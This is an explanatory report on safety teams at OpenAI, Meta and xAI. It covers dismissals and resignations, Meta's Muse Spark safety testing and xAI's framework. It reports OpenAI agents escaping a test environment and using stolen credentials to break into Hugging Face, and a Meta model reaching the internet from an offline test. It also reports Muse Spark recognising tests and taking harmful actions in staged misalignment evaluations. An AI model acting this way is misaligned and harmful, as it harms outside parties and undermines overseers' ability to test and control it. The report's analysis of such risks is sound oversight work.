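In February 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a New York Times guest essay whose headline compared the company's mistakes with Facebook's. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted a resignation letter on X, according to Future Humanism (2026).

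Sharma's departure bears more directly on safety staffing than Hitzig's. Sharma ran one of the groups that Anthropic names when asked about its safety research. Hitzig had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, and 10News connects the warnings with AI products that companies design for widespread engagement, a concern closer to product safety and consumer protection than to alignment.

Anthropic had another public resignation by early September. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit and attacked the company's safety practices, and that several current colleagues endorsed the criticism. Their endorsements suggest that they expected to keep their jobs and that dissatisfaction at Anthropic extended beyond Coxon.

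OpenAI's record looks much worse than those of the other two companies, but journalists follow OpenAI more closely. A group at Google could change its name or lose three people without any news coverage, so the lack of comparable stories about Google DeepMind is at best weak evidence that its teams are more stable.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed goes back to July, when a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed to complete a task. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

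All three researchers were close to this work or to the questions it raised. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. He also studied *chain-of-thought monitorability*, or how well people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading its reasoning, and had tried to find out why it had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni worked on monitorability and alignment evaluations, took part in the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Wang co-led the programme on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

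OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported an allegation that they shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was. On 9 October, after the letter appeared, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

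The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni discussed the cross-company work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to end her access, which it failed to do. The account's messages stayed mixed with hers, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to The Information, a technology publication, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also say nobody at the company had asked them about a rumoured leak of a board-level memo.

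Outsiders can't settle this while OpenAI keeps the alleged violations secret, but the two accounts are partly compatible. The letter says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. A researcher could have believed in good faith that a disclosure to METR was part of the job while a manager believed it broke a rule. If so, OpenAI can truthfully say it did not punish anyone for raising safety concerns. It would still have dismissed people for crossing limits it had not made clear, and the researchers could reasonably fear that former colleagues will now avoid outside experts. Balesni goes further and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, but nothing either side has published establishes this motive.

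The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, discussions with employees, publication and disputes. Such rules are needed because the field is so small. Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

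OpenAI still lost three people whose experience is rare. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff, their departure reduced that number by 1.5%, but it surely weakened the company's work on monitorability by much more.

### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the dismissals, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), and he argued that frontier AI work needs the kind of rigour expected at a nuclear plant. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

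Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's basic method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he called this trial and error and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as one example.

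The method has some merit, since real users find faults that no test anticipates. But a company can learn only from failures it can recover from, and Robinson argues that this condition becomes harder to meet with each generation of models. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Hiring more people would not fully address his concern. If a company releases models too quickly for anyone to examine them carefully, a larger team can examine more of each model but still runs out of time.

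Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, its source, reported no connection between Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals.

### Hiring for sales and for research

Job advertisements give some idea of how the companies around these safety teams are changing. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed positions open at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. Their "go-to-market" category covers sales and related roles, including technical staff who help customers adopt AI.

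| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| All research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Anthropic was advertising about two and a half sales positions for every research position, and OpenAI about four. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on computer chips made up 3% of its listings, so it had roughly 700 openings, of which about 200 were in sales and about 50 in research. The study has no separate category for safety, so its research figures combine alignment work with work on making models more capable. Some safety jobs, such as building filters or investigating abuse, may fall under engineering or operations instead.

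These figures are shares of open positions, so they don't show that either company was cutting safety research. Research's share could fall while the number of researchers grew. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing may produce ten hires or none, and that 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not exist yet. Google DeepMind can't be compared in the same way, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes DeepMind's models.

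The figures suggest that safety staff will become a smaller share of both companies unless safety hiring is much stronger than research hiring as a whole. Research on future models could still have enough staff. A company with ten times as many customers may need many more people to handle abuse, but it doesn't obviously need ten times as many to study whether its next model is deceptive.

A group's size doesn't determine its influence either. Curi describes a few elite researchers who can challenge executives because their skills are so scarce that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. After some of them criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. OpenAI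 says its policy positions reflect what it sees in its own technology.

Concern about safety also extends beyond the safety teams. According to Korbak and his co-authors, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If the company has about 200 safety staff and all of them signed, nearly half of the signatures still came from people with other jobs. The October dismissals suggest that employees' influence has limits, and perhaps that it protects safety specialists less than it protects the people who build the models.

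### What a large team can do

A team of two or three people can do excellent research, but only on one or two subjects. OpenAI's list has eight entries, and several require quite different skills. An expert in the internal computations of neural networks is not usually an expert in biological weapons. A larger organisation can also pursue competing approaches, which is valuable when nobody knows which will work. If reading a model's written reasoning becomes less reliable, as Korbak and his colleagues fear, a company with an interpretability group can still examine the model's internal computations.

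Testing every release takes even more people. Robinson's 12 launch reports in three and a half years average about one every 15 weeks. Each report may involve separate tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, for AI self-improvement and for alignment, as well as conversations with outside evaluators who need access and answers. Two or three people could run some standard tests and write up the results, but they would have little time to design better tests, and an emergency would stop their other work. The Hugging Face investigation took up the time of at least two OpenAI researchers who mainly worked on monitorability, but the company's other safety projects could continue.

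Large teams can also train newcomers, through fellowships and on the job. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and was running Safety Systems three years later. A beginner on a team of three has fewer people to learn from and almost no chance of rising that far without leaving. But training depends on experienced people staying long enough to teach, and OpenAI lost many of its most experienced safety staff between 2024 and 2026.

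## Meta: safety work inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta seems to have fewer safety researchers than any of the three large employers, but it publishes much more about the safety of its models than companies with fewer safety researchers do. The September 2025 list of safety organisations put Meta at five full-time equivalents. Seven months later, Meta published a safety report of more than 150 pages on one model, Muse Spark. Five people could hardly have done all the testing it describes, so probably the list's figure was too low, or Meta hired more people or borrowed them from other teams.

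### The team and its leaders

In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking its own models to find their weaknesses) and alignment, and a separate AI security team. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, credits the same two teams instead of individuals, so readers can't estimate the teams' sizes by counting authors. The first team belongs to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that Meta set up in mid-2025 to rebuild its AI work, so it can't be much older than that in its present form.

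Meta's safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, makes a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang, responsible for risk assessments, safeguards and safety reports. Meta does not name the director in the framework. Summer Yue was the contact for the April report and Nathaniel Li for the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* in July, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the director changed.

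Meta also promises in the framework that the Chief AI Officer will give the director enough people, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". This is a rare written commitment on safety staffing, but it doesn't mention alignment research or specify an amount, whereas OpenAI specified how much computing power it would give the Superalignment team.

In June 2026 Meta tried to add senior people by hiring Dawn Song, a computer-security professor at Berkeley, as a vice president of AI research. Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, her co-founders at the startup Virtue AI, joined too, along with some of its other staff, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. Virtue AI makes tools that automatically attack AI agents to find their flaws, and others that restrain agents while they run. Less than four months later, *Meta parts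 ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quoted a Meta spokesperson saying the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

### Meta's older research groups

Meta employed people on AI safety long before it had a superintelligence division. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, Meta said that its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had spent a decade working on safer AI systems and that its Responsible AI team worked on issues such as privacy and fairness. Within weeks, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the Responsible AI team and moving most of its members to generative AI products. They may have continued some of the same work there, but as product safety.

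FAIR still exists, and Meta's 2026 framework mentions it as a source of the company's AI research, but the Muse Spark report does not list it as an author. The newer division is now responsible for testing Meta's strongest models.

The Future of Life Institute's list of safety research includes nine Meta papers. Five date from 2024, before Meta Superintelligence Labs existed, so the team can have written at most four of them in its current division. The list excludes the team's main public output, its reports on Meta's own models.

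### The Muse Spark report

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and published the full safety report 20 days later. The team tested the model with and without its safeguards. One version had no alignment training, so it refused very little.

The most serious finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. Without safeguards, Muse Spark did well enough on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting that Meta could not rule out that the model could substantially help an attacker. Meta therefore rated it "high risk" in this area. After adding refusals, detection of persistent misuse and monitoring of users' behaviour over time, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". It rated the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control as moderate or lower from the start.

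With its safeguards on, the model refused 98% of dangerous requests on one biology test, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison may favor Meta's model, because the company tested its own finished product with every filter in place but tested its rivals' models through their APIs, which may lack some of the protections in their consumer apps.

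The results for the models themselves were more mixed. Lower is better on every row of this table.

| Failure rate in Meta's tests (%) | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to an attacker seeking help with cyber misuse | 9.0 | 59.0 | 31.7 | 32.8 |
| Breaks content rules under a persistent attacker | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
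| Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Takes harmful actions in staged tests of agent misalignment | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 |

Muse Spark was the best of the four models at resisting cyber misuse, but it did much worse than the OpenAI and Anthropic models on the three tests of agents. Meta called its results on hidden instructions and misuse of agents a baseline for the future, because the Meta AI assistant could not yet act through tools that users connected to it. That reason was sound in April but no longer held by October, when Meta was selling models designed for agents that may handle people's messages, calendars and private documents.

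Meta deserves some credit for publishing these figures, since several of them make its model look worse than its competitors' models. It also published an awkward finding from independent tests by Apollo Research. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of *evaluation awareness* Apollo had seen, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Most safety results would be worthless for a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

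The team looked for signs of this awareness in the model's responses. Muse Spark's responses included a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests. Meta suggests that the public availability of the test materials may have contributed to this gap. Awareness seemed to change the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release it.

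These results are fairly reassuring about the tests that mattered most for the release. But they depend on the model voicing its suspicions or visibly changing its behaviour, and Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently strategic model could make an evaluation look credible. Interpretability research might help here, but none of the team names Meta gave mentions it, although people elsewhere in the company may work on it.

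Meta borrowed some of its tests from outsiders. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes one of them, PropensityBench, which came from researchers at the university and the company Scale AI. Borrowing tests lets a smaller team cover more risks, but Muse Spark recognised the public benchmarks most often.

### Later models and an escape during testing

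Meta's later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that runs several agents together to reason about a problem, and concludes that this did not change the model's risk levels. For Muse Spark 1.1, the team again found high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower risk from loss of control. The team also interviewed the model about its training and deployment, which is more exploratory than the testing a release requires.

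In August 2026, Reuters reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described models gaining unauthorised internet access from test environments that were meant to be offline. The letter called "misconfigurations" with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The incident shows that a model can escape through somebody else's mistake before it can defeat well-designed monitoring. It doesn't prove that Meta's rating for loss of control was wrong, because the company reserves that term for cases in which people cannot feasibly regain control.

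Meta introduced its next major models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October with a shorter model card. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again rated the remaining risk in all three areas as moderate or lower. Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon".

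There was no sign of that report by early December, almost eight weeks after the launch. Meta's framework requires one "in a timely manner", which sets no deadline. Programmers could already use Muse Wonder, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), and the company was planning to bring it to its consumer app. Outsiders can't tell whether the team was short of people or still testing, or whether Meta didn't consider publication urgent.

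Product safety is a separate effort. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains how Meta's Muse agent works so that users can better judge how far to trust it. Sheasha is a software engineer and vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

### The second version of Meta's framework

The framework determines what the team must test and what happens if a result is bad. Meta published the first version in February 2025 and the second in April 2026, alongside Muse Spark. Staff first choose a catastrophic outcome to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons, then describe how someone could cause it, and then test whether a model would help substantially with any of those scenarios.

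Cybersecurity has one of the clearest thresholds. Testers give the model simple hacking exercises and allow ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and does not deploy it until harder tests are complete. Those tests include breaking into a realistic network without setting off its alarms.

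#### Loss of control

The second version added *loss of control*, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with potential for significant real-world impact, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta reasons that many routes to disaster involve the failure of the same few controls, so it tests those controls rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow.

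This part of Meta's framework concentrates on two abilities. The first is judging a model's safety before release, which could fail if AI development outpaced testing or if models behaved differently in tests than in real use. Muse Spark's evaluation awareness is directly relevant here. The second is monitoring a model in operation, which could fail if the model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them. This part of the framework brings Meta's routine testing much closer to alignment research, because it concerns what a model might do without any malicious user.

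#### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The other major change concerns models at the "critical" level, the highest of three. Under the first version, the instruction for a critical model was "Stop". According to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an online forum post that summarizes and criticizes that version, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not mitigate the risk. Tom's Guide interpreted the policy roughly as its headline put it, *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

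The instruction for critical models is now "Develop with Mitigations". Meta may continue developing such a model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Another part of the framework is stricter and requires tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Read that way, Meta would still have to halt work on a critical model until the safeguards were ready. A model can now also reach the critical level through dangers that arise during development, before anyone outside the company uses it.

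The new wording is probably weaker in practice, because nobody outside Meta has to agree that a risk is acceptable. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, assigns the risk level with the Director of Alignment and Risk, and approves the release. At the critical level, Meta promises tighter control over access to the model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as one of four companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and recommends that Meta set up audits of its framework.

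### Open release as a route to safety

For years Meta also looked to the public to check its models. It released the weights of its Llama models, and in a July 2024 essay its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models should be safer because many people can scrutinise them. He added that wide access would let large institutions use AI to restrain smaller malicious actors. Meta still makes part of this case in the 2026 framework, where it writes that outsiders can independently inspect open models and so improve the science of risk evaluation.

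If this is right, a company with open models needs fewer safety researchers of its own. Outsiders can examine an open model's internal computations and retrain it for experiments, which they usually can't do with a closed one. They also don't need the developer's permission to publish what they find.

The main objection to releasing weights is that a developer cannot recall them. When outside testers found ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before launch. If the weights had been released, Meta could not have fixed copies on other people's computers or monitored the people using them. Monitoring was one of the safeguards that brought the model's chemical and biological risk down from high. Anyone with the weights could also have trained the model to stop refusing requests. Meta did not test for this with Muse Spark because it was keeping the weights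 private.

Open release therefore requires more work from an in-house team before launch, even if it brings more outside help afterwards. That help also comes too late for some risks, because outsiders can study a finished model but can't watch its training or see how employees use it inside the company. Meta thinks loss of control could be about as likely inside the company as anywhere else.

Zuckerberg qualified his position in July 2025, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. Muse Spark was proprietary when it appeared in April 2026, although he promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama* describes the release as a turn away from Meta's open-weight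 strategy. Outside scrutiny can do much less for a model whose weights only Meta has than for an open-weight model like Llama.

Meta pays outsiders who report certain flaws, and its bounties cover some catastrophic risks. But the Future of Life Institute found no mentoring or grant programme at Meta for outside safety researchers. A fellowship like Anthropic's can fund months of work that may find nothing, which neither bounties for particular faults nor free model weights do.

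## xAI: reports of a very small safety team

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in March 2023. The company merged with Musk's social network, X, two years later, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. There is good evidence that xAI's safety team was tiny in 2025, but its size since then is unknown.

### The source of the figure

In February 2026, the Washington Post published *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It cites two unnamed people who said xAI's team for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' detailed request for comment.

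This narrow count left out X's safety teams and xAI's human data team, which oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's answers to improve them. It probably also left out product safety, which had its own senior leader. Far more than three people at the company dealt with harmful content in some way.

The figure is credible as a count of the team that dealt with severe risks, because it matches the three safety engineers xAI itself reported for the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. Unnamed former staff may hold grudges, but xAI had no obvious reason to understate its team's size.

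Nobody has published a later count. Mentat's summary of Parmy Olson's 2026 column also puts xAI's safety team at two or three people, but this probably repeats the Post's number, and xAI has not given the Index a new figure. At least four senior people with safety responsibilities have left since the company gave its own figure, so that figure may now be too high unless new hires have replaced them.

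### Safety staff from 2023 to 2025

One of xAI's early links to safety research was an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A staff list in Fortune (2023) places him on the company's advising team. An adviser can recommend tests, but employees have to run them and decide what to do about a bad result.

Hendrycks was still advising xAI in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) noted. Hendrycks wrote on X that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, according to TechCrunch, but xAI had not published the results. xAI took more than a month to release a model card. It responded faster to some visible faults in Grok's answers, changing the chatbot's prompts, posting the details on GitHub and promising to keep watching. A few engineers can make such repairs quickly, but only after somebody notices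 the fault, and a dangerous capability may stay hidden until a user misuses it.

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok, says he tried to raise safety problems inside xAI. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders. He sued in a California court in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of the case, adds that Kim had worried about Grok inciting discrimination and spreading information about weapons of mass destruction. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when that summary appeared. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

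These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. The reports also describe Kim as an engineer, not a member of the safety team, so he may not belong in the count of two or three.

Siddiqui and colleagues report more departures in early December 2025, when three of the few senior leaders overseeing product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. The site is obscure, but its job descriptions match the Post's account. None of them gave a reason for leaving.

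Later that month xAI added image-editing tools to X that let anyone with an account alter photographs of real people. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk said he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company would fix any bug that let users get around this.

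The problem began before the departures. A person who worked with the image generator told the Post that users had been asking Grok to "undress" people since the spring of 2025, and that it complied about 90% of the time. All three leaders still worked at xAI for most of that period. Safety staff at X had also repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images. More staff would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on such warnings. The team's small size may still have done some harm, because X's safety staff had trouble working out whom at xAI to contact.

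### The accounts of former employees and Musk's reply

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led both research and safety at xAI, announced his departure on 10 February 2026. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that another co-founder, Tony Wu, had resigned the day before, and that at least six other researchers had left within weeks. By then, half of the twelve founders had left. Ba made no public complaint about safety and said he would stay close to the team as a friend. xAI did not immediately comment.

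Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge that week were much harsher. One, who had left earlier in 2026, said in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) that "safety is a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let the safety team go and that little review of its models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. By this account, engineers released their work immediately, and for a long time nobody reviewed it first.

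The second statement is an exaggeration if the first source was right about the filters. The claim that xAI let its safety team go is also hard to reconcile with the Post's report that month that the company was recruiting for its AI safety team after the image scandal. Both could be true if xAI had lost most of the old team and was starting to build another. The two sources had already left, so they couldn't have seen much of any rebuilding.

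Field also notes that the new organisation chart Musk posted on X had no safety team. It divided the company into Grok's main and voice models, coding, images and video, and Macrohard, a project to imitate whole companies in software. A team of three could easily work inside one of these divisions without appearing on the chart. If it did, its members presumably reported to someone whose main job was to ship a product.

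Musk said that the reorganisation was meant to "improve speed of execution" and had required parting with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to criticism about safety by writing on X that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), a reposted news article. He argued that Tesla and SpaceX make the world's safest cars and rockets without a large, separate safety department. He said such departments are often "fake" and exist to "assuage the concerns of outsiders".

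Musk has a point that a safety department can be powerless. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that reviews safety evidence, and a large staff doesn't change that. The engineers who build a model may also fix a fault faster than a separate team that has to persuade them to fix it.

His comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. A rocket explosion is obvious, but a model that deceives its trainers could look normal to the engineers who work on it every day. Regulators license rocket launches and set crash standards for cars, but no US agency has to approve a new AI model. Safety work also requires some rare knowledge, and a good software engineer can't be expected to know whether an answer about growing viruses would help a terrorist. If engineers released their work without review, as the second source said, they had little opportunity to do the safety work that Musk considered part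 of their jobs.

### The December 2025 framework

xAI (2025) updated its safety framework on 30 December, within weeks of the three leaders' announcements. The framework covers malicious use and loss of control, and xAI presents it as complying with California's SB 53. It lists seven tests, two of which have a numerical limit for releasing a model.

| Test | What it measures | Limit for release |
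|---|---|---|
| Internal biology and chemistry questions | How often the model answers restricted questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| MASK | How often the model lies under pressure, judged against its answers to neutral questions | Less than 1 in 2 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of virology laboratory work | None |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, by multiple choice | None |
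| BioLP-bench | Ability to find the mistake that would ruin a biology experiment | None |
| Cybench | Ability to solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises | None |
| Sycophancy test | Excessive flattery in ordinary conversation | None |

The limit for dishonesty is loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The biology and chemistry limit is stricter, but a model could still pass while answering almost 5% of restricted questions. xAI plans to add limits for other tests.

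One engineer could probably run most of the public tests in a few days, because other people wrote the questions. But the framework also commits xAI to work that takes much longer, including regularly checking whether the tests are still adequate, maintaining the filters that block weapons-related conversations, and trying to break the model's safeguards. xAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and says it is working on more realistic ones. This requires research that much larger teams have not finished.

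For biological and chemical weapons, xAI worked with outside experts, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, to identify the steps where a model's help would matter most. These steps include planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, and carrying out particular laboratory methods. xAI had not yet found similar steps for cyberattacks, so it relied on training and instructing its models to refuse to help with them. Outside experts let a small team cover subjects its members don't know, but its staff still have to turn the advice into filters and check that they work with each new model.

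xAI assigns the continuing work to "risk owners", who must reduce the risks they are responsible for, audit whether the company follows the framework, and watch for serious incidents. The framework gives no number of owners and does not require that they work on safety full time. An engineer on Grok's main model could be one. This is consistent with Musk's view that safety is everyone's job, but it may also mean that the people auditing a release are the ones trying to finish it.

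The company also relies on the public. Grok answers questions openly on X, where anyone can point out a bad reply and xAI can react to it. This probably works well for flattery or insults, but it works badly for weapons because someone who gets useful help with a weapon has no reason to report it. xAI admits elsewhere in the framework that most AI use is private and that this limits what outsiders can catch.

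The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure tying the thresholds in xAI's framework to deployment decisions. The first finding is partly due to xAI not answering the 2026 questionnaire. On the second, xAI does call its two limits criteria for deployment, but the framework does not specify who stops a release when a model exceeds one. It also allows for releases whose expected benefits outweigh the risk a test has revealed, which could be used to justify releasing a model that fails. xAI has also fallen in the Index's rankings.

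### Moderators and alignment researchers

After the image scandal, xAI advertised several safety jobs. One, for a member of technical staff, involved building machine-learning models to detect abuse, spam and threats to child safety. The Post also mentions a manager role dealing with law enforcement.

xAI's undated advertisement for a *Manager, Safety Operations* describes this type of work in more detail. The manager leads a team of analysts in Bastrop, Texas, who act on content that breaks the company's terms of service. The team also handles appeals, labels examples for training Grok, and looks for new kinds of abuse. It works shifts that include a weekend day. xAI prefers candidates who have managed moderation at a social media company. Experience attacking language models to find their weaknesses is useful but optional.

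The advertisement includes "minimizing existential risks" among the job's effects. That phrase usually refers to human extinction, but the listed duties have little to do with it. Moderators and alignment researchers could not easily do each other's jobs. A moderator applies the company's existing rules to content that users have already posted or requested, while an alignment researcher might have to design an experiment to find out whether a model follows every rule only because someone is watching.

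The two kinds of work overlap, because the analysts' labels go into Grok's training and so affect how the model behaves as well as which posts stay online. In January 2026, xAI most obviously lacked moderators. Grok was doing what users asked when it undressed people in photographs, and a specialist in deceptive models could have done little about that. Hiring moderators was a sensible response to the scandal, but it could make xAI's safety staff much larger without adding anyone to study the risks of future models.

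### Staffing under SpaceX

In March, after the purchase, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was trying to hire aggressively and was reconsidering applicants whom xAI had rejected. The two recruits Fortune named came from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. By June every original co-founder except Musk had left, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026). The company is now called SpaceXAI. Constantin's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (2026) reports that Musk plans to rename it again but has set no date.

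Musk has meanwhile spoken more strongly about the risks. In mid-September 2026 he said, "The danger of AI is very significant at this point" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). He also more or less agreed that AI has about a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower AI development, and later explained that he agreed about the danger but not with the whole plan.

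Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release, so that companies would no longer be left to judge their own. Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, notes that the proposal would include Chinese companies. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, and Musk argued that they could start without waiting for a new regulator. But the work would fall unevenly. To do its share, xAI would need people to examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers as well as its own, which three engineers could not do properly.

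There is no public evidence that the company hired safety staff after Musk's remarks, though it may have done so without announcing it. About a week after the remarks, it released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety improvements, so somebody there was working on safety. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that in October a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, told a New York City Council hearing about Grok's safety risks and his own dismissal.

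## Mistral: safety work at Europe's leading developer

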